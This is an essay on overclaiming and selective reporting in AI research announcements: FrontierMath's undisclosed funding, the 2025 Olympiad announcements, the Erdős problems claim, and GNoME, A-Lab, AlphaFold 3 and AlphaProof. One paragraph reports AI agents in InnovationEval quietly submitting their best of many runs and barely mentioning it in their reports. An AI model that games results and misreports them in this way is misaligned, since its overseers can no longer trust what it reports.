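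Academics leave out failures too. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96 per cent reported a positive result, compared with 44 per cent of 71 registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish whatever the outcome. Researchers may save that format for riskier ideas, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

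Selection can also occur in the choice of what to compare a result with. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids and similar systems. Of these, 76 reported beating standard methods, but 60 of those had used a weak comparison. Some compared the speed of a quick, rough method with that of a slow, precise one that would have run much faster at lower precision. McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, and it beat the machine-learning system in seven. Many of the original papers came from universities, so this kind of error also occurs at institutions without a share price.

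Medicine's main remedy is registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials unless they were registered before the first patient enrolled, which lets outsiders count the trials whose results are never published. No comparable register exists for attempts on open mathematical problems, but a company could still publish how many problems it tried, how it chose them, how many attempts each one got and how much help people gave.

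Collecting those figures is becoming harder because AI agents now run many of the attempts. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their logs referred to this, but their reports mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Little of the apparent improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that broke the task's limits. A company's staff could pass on such a result in good faith without knowing how many runs the agents had discarded, unless someone counted them in the logs.

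## Three claims of 2024 and 2025: a benchmark score, the Mathematical Olympiad and the Erdős problems

A company can choose to publish only its best run after a test, but it can also be involved beforehand by paying for the test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. The research institute Epoch AI introduced this benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. A model gets one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private because a model trained on a problem may reproduce the answer without solving it.

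### The FrontierMath score

OpenAI presented o3, a then-unreleased model, in a livestream on 20 December 2024. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said that every model on the market scored below 2 per cent on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI had got o3 above 25 per cent internally in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computing on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Chen's remarks.

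On the same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, which thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. The connection became widely known only in January 2025, through a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Fortune (2025) identified its writer as a contractor for Epoch. The contributing mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss problems even by email, in case the answers leaked. Many of them did not know that an AI company had the right to see their work.

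Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the benchmark's November launch but received only in time for the o3 announcement. For about six weeks, therefore, the public took FrontierMath for an independent test.

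Epoch was partly at fault. Its contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name the company, but it told only some of them. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised on the forum and wrote that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, though only verbally. Several people on the forum pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. If engineers try ten versions of a training method and keep whichever scores best on FrontierMath, the final score will overstate the model's ability, even though no problem entered the training data. Other companies could not have done this, since they did not have the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine,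 but he wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-back problems, which it was still preparing.

Glazer also thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but a record score impresses investors and customers. A better reason to believe the figure is that OpenAI was going to release o3 within months, and Epoch was free to test it and publish whatever it found.

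Epoch tested the public o3 and found that it scored about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had reported in December. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch's results to 18 April 2025, just after the model's release. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The two tests may have covered 180 and 290 problems, in which case luck alone would very rarely produce a gap of 15 points. Computing power is probably the main reason, because Chen had mentioned it in December and the released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had shown. BusinessGhana adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to Epoch's. The 25 per cent was therefore probably true of the system OpenAI ran, but people who used o3 in April got a weaker one.

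The relevant norm is disclosure of funding, which readers of a benchmark score need as much as readers of a drug trial do. Disclosure would have taken very little space. Our World in Data (2026), which charts FrontierMath results, now notes in one sentence that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. In 2024, an honest notice would also have needed to mention who held the solutions.

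Carelessness explains why Epoch told some mathematicians more than others, but it does not explain a confidentiality clause. OpenAI may have wanted to hide from rivals what kind of reasoning it was working on, or feared that rivals would refuse to be judged by a test it owned. It also had reason to want the benchmark to look independent. On 27 December, a week after presenting o3, it wrote on its blog that it needed to raise more capital than it had imagined, and a record is more persuasive on somebody else's test than on one's own. However, a company determined to hide the connection would not have let Epoch thank it publicly on the day of the announcement. Commercial interest is still the best explanation, but without OpenAI's own reasons for the clause, it is hard to tell how much was fear of rivals and how much was a wish to impress investors.

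QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which Epoch then declared saturated.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. At the 2025 contest, in Queensland, 67 of the 630 students won gold medals. The organisers invited some AI companies to a side event and let them test unreleased models privately on the new problems. They asked the companies to withhold their results until 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reported that Harmonic, a start-up that took part, published the request on 20 July.

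Harmonic published it because OpenAI had already announced its result. On Saturday 19 July, at about 6 p.m. in Queensland, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote on X that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points, the threshold for gold. It had solved the first five problems and given no answer to the sixth. Google DeepMind announced the same score, on the same five problems, on Monday 21 July. According to GDN Online, the president of the IMO's board, Gregor Dolinar, told Reuters that the competition had let the cooperating companies publish that day. Harmonic kept to the date of 28 July.

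OpenAI was not one of the cooperating companies. Its researcher Noam Brown said that the organisers had emailed about two months earlier to invite it to a version of the contest in Lean. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and that nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language. Brown also said he had spoken to an organiser, whom he later described as a board member, before the post went out. By his account, the organiser asked OpenAI to wait until after the closing ceremony, OpenAI did so, and nobody asked for a longer delay.

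Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the request differently, saying the board had originally asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Willison reproduces both men's posts in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The two accounts are compatible if the board asked only the companies it was working with, and a single organiser answered Brown's question without mentioning the request.

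People at the contest were still annoyed. Joseph Myers, who was there, described their reaction in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, an online discussion among Lean users that Jiang (2025) started. Myers had talked to the IMO's secretary general at the closing party and wrote with her agreement. The jury and the coordinators, who mark the students' work, generally felt that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce so soon. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week.

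There was also a more serious allegation that OpenAI had published before the closing ceremony. The writer on the forum page *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* attributes it to a friend. But Myers complained only that the post came before the closing party, and *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a commentary on the two announcements, places the post between the ceremony and the party. The allegation is probably a distorted version of Myers's complaint.

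The norm here is about timing, and OpenAI did not clearly break it. It had accepted nothing from the organisers, so it owed them less than DeepMind did. But the reason for waiting applied to everyone. Students who had trained for years deserved a few days of attention, and a headline about a machine would take it from them. Brown evidently understood this, since he asked an organiser about it, but a more careful company would have asked the board.

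DeepMind's patience was also partly self-interested. In return for cooperating, it got IMO coordinators to mark its answers, and it put the word "officially" in the title of its announcement. OpenAI had instead hired former IMO medallists. Three of them graded each proof, and Wei said they agreed on every one. Being paid by OpenAI gave them a conflict of interest, but this mattered little for correctness because the company posted the proofs online for anyone to check. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team considered having ChatGPT tidy up the model's awkward prose but published the originals for transparency.

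Neither kind of grading could establish how the models had produced the proofs. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped. Brown would say only that OpenAI's run had been "very expensive". These details matter because models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compared this to letting several students work separately and hand in only their best answer, which would raise human scores too.

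Some mathematicians had foreseen the trouble. In June, in the discussion Jiang had begun, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London worried that companies that did badly could keep quiet, because nobody knew which ones were entering. Myers wrote that companies wanting a fair assessment should already have been asking the organisers for coordinators to mark their answers. This weakens OpenAI's defence that nobody had offered it a contest in ordinary language, because it could have asked for one. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. In a separate discussion of the result, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), Buzzard called OpenAI's haste distasteful and others asked for a paper on its methods.

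Rivalry best explains the haste. Only one company could be first to announce a gold-medal score, and a screenshot suggesting that DeepMind had also reached gold was already circulating on X that weekend. But rivalry fits Brown's account better than the idea that OpenAI knowingly broke an embargo. If OpenAI had known that its competitors were bound until 28 July, it could have waited a week, pleased the organisers and still announced first. It needed to hurry only if it did not know the date or particularly wanted the publicity around the ceremony.

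OpenAI had a financial reason to race for the result. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital, which invests in OpenAI, told the team on Sequoia's podcast that an IMO gold medal had been on the slides when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched to the firm in 2021. OpenAI was raising money that summer, and Wei mentioned in his thread that GPT-5 was coming soon, though he specified that it was not the model that had earned the gold. None of this required OpenAI to announce the result that Saturday, since an investor would have been just as impressed on the 28th, as long as OpenAI was still first.

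The scores were weaker evidence of progress than the excitement suggested. Epoch AI judged in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had done. But some of the bold talk was justified. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician then visiting DeepMind, told Reuters that AI was less than a year away from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed ten months later.

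In July 2025 the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, heard that some AI companies had received invitations to compete on site. The invitations had come out of sponsorship talks rather than from the committee, and one company was taking part. The committee's minutes (IOI, 2025) record one member's warning about the "immense backlash" at the IMO. People there had complained about a lack of transparency and advance notice as well as the distraction from the students, so one company's post was not the only cause of the anger.

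### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions across more than a thousand papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, erdosproblems.com, and marking each as open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. He worked largely alone at first, and no one could have read everything that might contain a solution.

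In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the Erdős problems site when he noticed that problem 339 seemed too easy to be unsolved. He gave it to ChatGPT, which found a published solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and the two used the model to search for lost solutions to other problems, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* They found published solutions to ten and partial progress on about ten others.

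The claim became stronger as OpenAI's staff repeated it. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the sequence. "Found" could mean either worked out or looked up, but it was false that the problems were "previously unsolved".

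Bloom replied on X that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about, in which other people had already solved the problems. Hassabis called the affair embarrassing. Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. Other OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised.

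Weil's post violated the norm of accurate description and also undermined correct attribution. Christian Pommerenke had solved one of the "unsolved" problems, number 1043, in 1961, so anyone who believed the post would have credited his work to a machine. Weil's claim was also worse than hype in Intemann's sense, which doesn't require a false statement. If he had written only that GPT-5 "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems, the wording would have been defensible but would still have misled most readers.

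Carelessness is the best explanation. A deliberate lie would have been exposed quickly, since Sellke's accurate version was already public, the owner of the database was on the same platform, and anybody who looked up the ten problems would have discovered the mistake. There was also no obvious financial reason to post that week, because OpenAI had completed a large sale of employees' shares about two weeks before. But carelessness doesn't explain why the mistake flattered the company. An executive whose job is to show that AI can do science wants such a story to be true, and is less likely to check it with a colleague. The Decoder was harder on the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who had also used the phrase "found solutions" and, unlike Weil, knew what the model had contributed.

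A similar mistake two months later shows that the wish to be first can produce this kind of error without a commercial motive. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate with no company to promote, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had got from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977, and Barreto wrote that he had "fallen for this twice" (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Barreto's claim was more cautious than Weil's, however. He wrote "to the best of our knowledge", posted the proof where experts would see it and, when corrected, urged everyone to search the literature more carefully.

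### Why finding old proofs was useful

Bloom told OpenAI's staff that the model's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without embellishment. Sawhney and Sellke's description of their searches supports him. It appeared in November 2025 in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues. For each open problem, they gave GPT-5 a link to the page or a picture of it and told it to look for a solution even though the problem was labelled open. They never saw it invent a reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

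An ordinary search engine needs the right words, and mathematicians in different fields use different words for the same idea. Problem 339 came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. Pommerenke had dealt with problem 1043 in a side remark between two theorems, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. Even the published review of his paper did not mention the remark.

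In one case the model also had to do a little mathematics. In part of problem 750, Erdős asked for a certain kind of graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Among any finite number m of its points, there must be nearly m/2 with no lines between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper about graphs with a slightly different property: after discarding a small fraction ε of any m points, one can divide the rest into two groups with no lines inside either group. The larger group must contain at least half of the remaining (1 − ε)m points, which is nearly m/2. This step answers Erdős's question, and although it is easy, a search engine would not have supplied it.

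Knowing that a problem is solved saves people from spending months on it. Bloom had built the site partly to clear away the forgotten and easy questions and leave the hard ones. Other mathematicians soon began posting unsuccessful AI searches too, which are weak evidence that a problem is open. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped to mark about 100 problems as solved, mostly by finding existing work. In January a team led by Google DeepMind had described a search of 700 problems listed as open, in which it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. By stating how many problems it had tried and separating new proofs from old ones, the team avoided both Weil's mistake and the missing denominator.

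Literature search also helps give credit to earlier authors whose work an AI might reproduce without naming them. Bubeck and colleagues include a warning from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory, the study of how to protect data from errors. After several bad arguments, it produced an elegant proof. They then learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had published the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without naming him. When they later asked a new copy of the model for information about the problem, it named Alon's paper. A company that wants to announce an AI proof can therefore use the same model to check for earlier proofs with little effort.

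### Announcements on social media

Wei, Brown and Weil all posted under their own names. Readers treat such posts as company announcements, especially when the writer is a vice-president. But scientists do not have to approve a personal post about their work, as they do most university press releases. If Weil had sent Sellke his sentence before posting it, Sellke could have corrected it quickly.

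Short posts also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Sellke's "listed as open" and Weil's "previously unsolved" are about the same length, so lack of space doesn't explain the change. "Listed as" looks like a minor detail to someone who doesn't know how Bloom's site works, but it limited Sellke's claim to the problems' status on that site.

Companies choose which results to announce, and social media adds a second selection. Tao has pointed out that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to say so, and that if they do, their posts are less likely to spread. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a tool succeeds on 5 of 100 problems, that users report every success but only one failure in five, and that people share each reported success ten times as often as each reported failure. Users will report 5 successes and 19 failures, and successes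 will be shared 50 times for every 19 shares of failures. Even if every report is accurate, about 72 per cent of the shared posts that someone scrolls through will describe successes, although the tool fails on 95 per cent of the problems.

The same speed helps with corrections. Bloom could contradict an OpenAI executive without a journal or newspaper, and he did so where the executive's own readers would see it. Rivals helped to spread the correction. Hassabis had a commercial interest in OpenAI's embarrassment, but his criticism was fair. Competitors who read one another's claims closely provide some of the scrutiny that Merton expected from colleagues.

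Deleting a post is a poor substitute for correcting it. A journal attaches a correction to the original paper, so that later readers find both. After Weil deleted his post, people who had already seen it got no notice that it was wrong, and anyone studying the episode must rely on screenshots and news reports. Willison handled a smaller mistake better. He had repeated a rumour that DeepMind announced its Olympiad result late because it was waiting for Google's publicity department. When Hassabis gave the real reason, Willison left the rumour on the page, marked it as inaccurate and added Hassabis's explanation.

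## Google DeepMind's papers in Nature: new crystals, AlphaFold 3 and AlphaProof

No referee saw Weil's sentence about the Erdős problems before he posted it. Google DeepMind's work is a good test of whether journal review prevents such trouble, because since 2023 *Nature* has published the company's papers on crystals, protein structures and mathematical proofs. Independent experts reviewed all of them, but scientists have still complained about what the company claimed, what it withheld and how long it waited.

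### Two million crystals

Batteries, computer chips and solar panels depend on inorganic crystals, and finding a useful new one can take months of laboratory work. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), posted on DeepMind's website on 29 November 2023, announced that an AI system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". *Nature* published the paper on GNoME the same day.

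*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that GNoME proposes crystals. It can swap some of the elements in a known crystal for others, which produced more than a billion candidates. It can also start from a chemical formula alone and try 100 random arrangements of the atoms. A neural network discards candidates that look unpromising, and a slower physics calculation, density functional theory, works out the energy of the rest. The results then go back into the network's training data. After six rounds, more than 80 per cent of the element-swapped structures that the network picked passed the physics calculation, up from less than 6 per cent at the start.

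In the technical sense used here, a crystal is "stable" if it has less energy than any mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms in the same proportions, since otherwise it would tend to turn into that mixture. A crystal with an energy of −2.00 units per atom is stable if the best competing mixture has −1.95, but it stops counting as stable if somebody finds a mixture at −2.03. Materials scientists call the set of crystals that currently count as stable the convex hull. GNoME's 2.2 million crystals were stable when compared with everything in the earlier databases, but many were not when compared with the other crystals GNoME had found, which left about 381,000 on the updated hull. These energies are calculated for absolute zero, so stability gives chemists only some reason to think they could make a crystal.

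"New" meant absent from the databases that the team had copied in March 2021.

DeepMind did not explain the figure of 800 years in its post, but it did write that computational methods had found 28,000 stable materials over the previous decade, which is 2,800 a year. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. If DeepMind calculated the figure this way, it compared unlike things, because the 28,000 were on the hull and most of the 2.2 million are not. Counting only the 381,000 that are gives about 136 years, a figure that is still remarkable and that the company could have used.

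There is good evidence that GNoME's predictions are often right. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of its crystals. The Materials Project, a large public database, added 3,182 compositions after the team copied it. GNoME's own database contained 2,202 of them and had the right structure for 91 per cent of those. *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese e-book on automated science, compares the 380,000 predicted crystals with the 736, a ratio of more than 500 to one. Nobody has tried to make most of the other crystals, so this isn't a failure rate. But the laboratories made the 736 without GNoME's help, so it is odd to count them among an AI's discoveries.

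Cheetham and Seshadri, two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They proposed that a prediction should be credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three. They read the first 250 entries in an online selection of the crystals and drew ten more at random from the full list of 384,870. They matched all ten to structures already on record, usually with different elements.

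Their main objection concerns disorder. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike that they take each other's places at random in a real crystal. The physics calculation ignores the effects of temperature and puts each element in its own fixed position, which makes the crystal less symmetrical, so it appears to be new. If this happened often, the list would contain too many crystals of low symmetry, and it does. The four most common symmetry types on the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they account for about 34 per cent of the entries. Among crystals that people have made, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1 per cent.

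Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 41,667 entries, 11 per cent of the list, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which chemists can get only in tiny amounts. One compound, TbSmF₃₀, had so much fluorine that the crystal contained some of it as loose molecules.

The symmetry count is stronger evidence than the ten random entries. DeepMind claimed more than 45,500 new structural types, so at least 12 per cent of its stable crystals should belong to one, and a random draw of ten would miss all of them up to 28 per cent of the time. A known structure with new elements in it can also be a good new compound. DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it had reused known structures by design and stood by every claim in the paper. Its statement called the crystals "candidate materials", which is close to the wording its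 critics Cheetham and Seshadri had suggested, "a list of proposed compounds". They thought the underlying approach was sound.

Later work supports both sides. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of GNoME's published crystals with 81,531 formulas that experimenters had recorded since 1980. Only 3.6 per cent of the crystals used a combination of elements found in the experimental record, but 76.8 per cent had proportions found there. The novelty was therefore mostly in the choice of elements, at least in this sample, which DeepMind had selected by a rule it did not fully describe. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) shows how easily computer-generated crystals can appear new. It compared several sets of them with the Materials Project database alone, using one common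 method, and found no match for at least 97.9 per cent of each set. The same was true of crystals from simple baseline methods.

By December 2025 some critics wanted *Nature* to retract the GNoME paper. *OT: AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a forum post that reproduces a news article from *Chemical & Engineering News*, reports that Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's database. Removing them would shrink the list by only about 0.3 per cent, so they matter mainly as a sign of poor quality control. Kurlin also thinks that more than 10 per cent of the stable crystals are near-duplicates of known ones. That would matter more, but the figure depends on how similar two crystals must be to count as near-duplicates, and Kurlin is promoting his own method of measuring similarity.

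Retraction seems too harsh for the GNoME paper, because its calculations mostly hold up. Its framing was weaker, and the referees let some of it through, including the abstract's phrase "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". DeepMind went further in its own post, saying that GNoME had multiplied the number of "technologically viable" materials. No referee had to approve that phrase, because *Nature* reviewed only the paper. Nobody had shown that the new crystals could do anything useful, and thousands of them contain the radioactive element actinium.

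A direct commercial motive is hard to see. DeepMind gave away the structures of its stable crystals and was not selling crystals. Google launched Gemini, its new family of AI models, a week later, and a striking scientific result may have helped the launch, but journals usually set their own publication dates.

### The robot laboratory at Berkeley

DeepMind's post also promoted a second paper in the same issue of *Nature*, about the A-Lab, built by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. There, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products, while software chooses the recipes. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made "41 novel compounds" from a list of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent.

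The connection with GNoME was looser than the post implied. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team used DeepMind's data only to cross-check that they were stable. Merchant and Cubuk co-authored the paper because they had done that check. Most of the funding came from the US Department of Energy.

The A-Lab shines X-rays on the powder to find out what it has made. The X-rays scatter at angles that depend on how the atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks that roughly identifies the compound. Software then adjusts a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, wrote on X that the paper had very serious problems. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University contacted him, and they and their colleagues reviewed all 43 compounds that the Berkeley group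 claimed, including two that had needed human help.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials, because it had misidentified most of its products and the few it got right were already known. They argued first that a good fit between a new crystal and the X-ray pattern proves little unless one also checks whether known compounds would fit as well, which they often did. Their second argument was about disorder, where different elements sit at random in the same positions in a crystal, as sodium and potassium can when table salt and potassium chloride form a single crystal. A computer that puts them in neat alternating positions will predict a new compound, but anyone who follows the recipe may just get the familiar mixture. Leeman and colleagues thought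 this had probably happened with two thirds of the claimed successes.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he readily accepted that a person could analyse the samples' X-ray patterns better than the software had. The aim, he explained, was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he added data that he thought confirmed the compounds. His reply is a reasonable defence of the robots, but it doesn't address the complaint about the word "novel". Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach deserved to appear in a leading journal, but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the laboratory had made.

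*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai*, almost 26 months after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, with new referees checking the work, and found four of the 40 inconclusive, which reduced the final count to 36 of 57, or 63 per cent. They also wrote that "novel" could be misinterpreted, and that they had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science".

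That reading is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which originally included "novel materials". It looks like what LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting", though the authors may have been sincere. Kurlin notes in *Duplicate dilemma* that the correction removed almost every "novel" and "discovery". The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

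The two groups still disagree about what the A-Lab made. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that none of the 36 patterns fits properly without the target compound. But they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the A-Lab could have made most of its targets without making anything unknown to chemists.

Peer review failed at first and then partly worked. The original referees accepted a claim of novelty that specialists rejected within days. The specialists could show why they rejected it because the Berkeley group had published its X-ray data. The correction came much later, and not everyone who saw the claim has seen it. In August 2026, DeepMind's post still credited the A-Lab with "more than 41 new materials". The laboratory is now busier than ever, and Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in July 2026 that it works at about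 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Palgrave and Schoop could not have done the same for DeepMind's next big paper, on AlphaFold 3, which *Nature* published on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind released the code for the second version in 2021, and biologists used it widely and adapted it for other purposes, such as designing proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. The small-molecule predictions were the commercially interesting part, because most drugs are small molecules.

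DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. It supplied pseudocode, an outline of the program in words and mathematics, and a website where people could make up to ten predictions a day for non-commercial purposes. At that rate, testing the system on 400 pairs of proteins and molecules would have taken one user 40 days. Nobody could test it on drugs, because the website offered only a short list of molecules. The Fraser Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, counted 20 natural metabolites and ions on the list, and complained that it could not reproduce the figures in the paper.

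Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight other scientists wrote an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Retraction Watch reported in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that one of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had reviewed the paper for the journal and never received the code "despite repeated requests". The scientists thought that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then it might be impossible to tell whether the copy matched the original. They accused *Nature* of not enforcing its written policies, which require authors to make code available to reviewers and publish it with the paper. In their view, DeepMind had disclosed about as much as they would expect in "an announcement on a company website".

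DeepMind had a commercial reason to limit access to AlphaFold 3, because Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, was using it to look for drugs. In January 2024 Isomorphic had signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5 million upfront and could be worth almost $3 billion if the work succeeded. DeepMind did not hide this interest. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, drawing on *Nature*'s news pages, reports that the company said the website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting its business.

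*Nature*'s editors gave other reasons for publishing the paper without its code. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief, appeared to cite biosecurity and ethics, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. The worry is that a program that predicts how molecules bind to proteins might help someone design a poison. In a 2024 editorial, *AlphaFold3*, the editors also argued that private companies do much of the world's research and publish little of it, so journals should work with them. The Fraser Lab called it a "canard" that companies would stop publishing if they had to follow the same rules as everyone else.

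DeepMind soon gave way and promised to release the code within six months, which it did on 11 November 2024. The licence allows only non-commercial use. The trained weights, the numbers the program needs to make predictions, go to academics who apply for them. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told other researchers to expect approval in two or three days.

By then, others had rebuilt much of AlphaFold 3. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model in September 2024, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another, Boltz-1, in November, with code and weights that companies could also use. The pseudocode was evidently good enough to work from, though rebuilding the model took months.

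In outside tests described in 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill of the University of Basel altered the part of a protein that holds a molecule in place, so that the molecule should no longer have stuck. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs still tended to put it there. This doesn't refute the accuracy figures in the *Nature* paper, but it suggests that the programs have partly memorised where molecules usually go, which would matter to a company planning to design entirely new drugs. Dunbrack might have looked for such weaknesses if he had been able to run the code.

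### AlphaProof's fifteen months

*Nature* published the AlphaProof paper long after DeepMind announced the system's silver-medal score in July 2024. DeepMind disclosed the main caveats in its announcement. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on some of them, far longer than students get. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, two mathematicians with long experience of the Olympiad, marked the solutions. DeepMind said it planned to release more technical details soon.

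DeepMind did not publish the details until 12 November 2025. The paper explained how DeepMind had turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. It also described how the system generated many variations of a hard problem and trained itself on those first. The 2024 post had mentioned this method in one sentence, without enough detail for anyone to reproduce it.

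Because the solutions were in Lean, people could be sure they were correct despite the delay in publishing the paper. But the delay hurt researchers building similar systems a good deal, because the field was moving so fast. By the time the paper came out, general-purpose models from OpenAI and DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores without using Lean, and groups such as the Chinese company DeepSeek had published Lean provers with weights that anyone could download.

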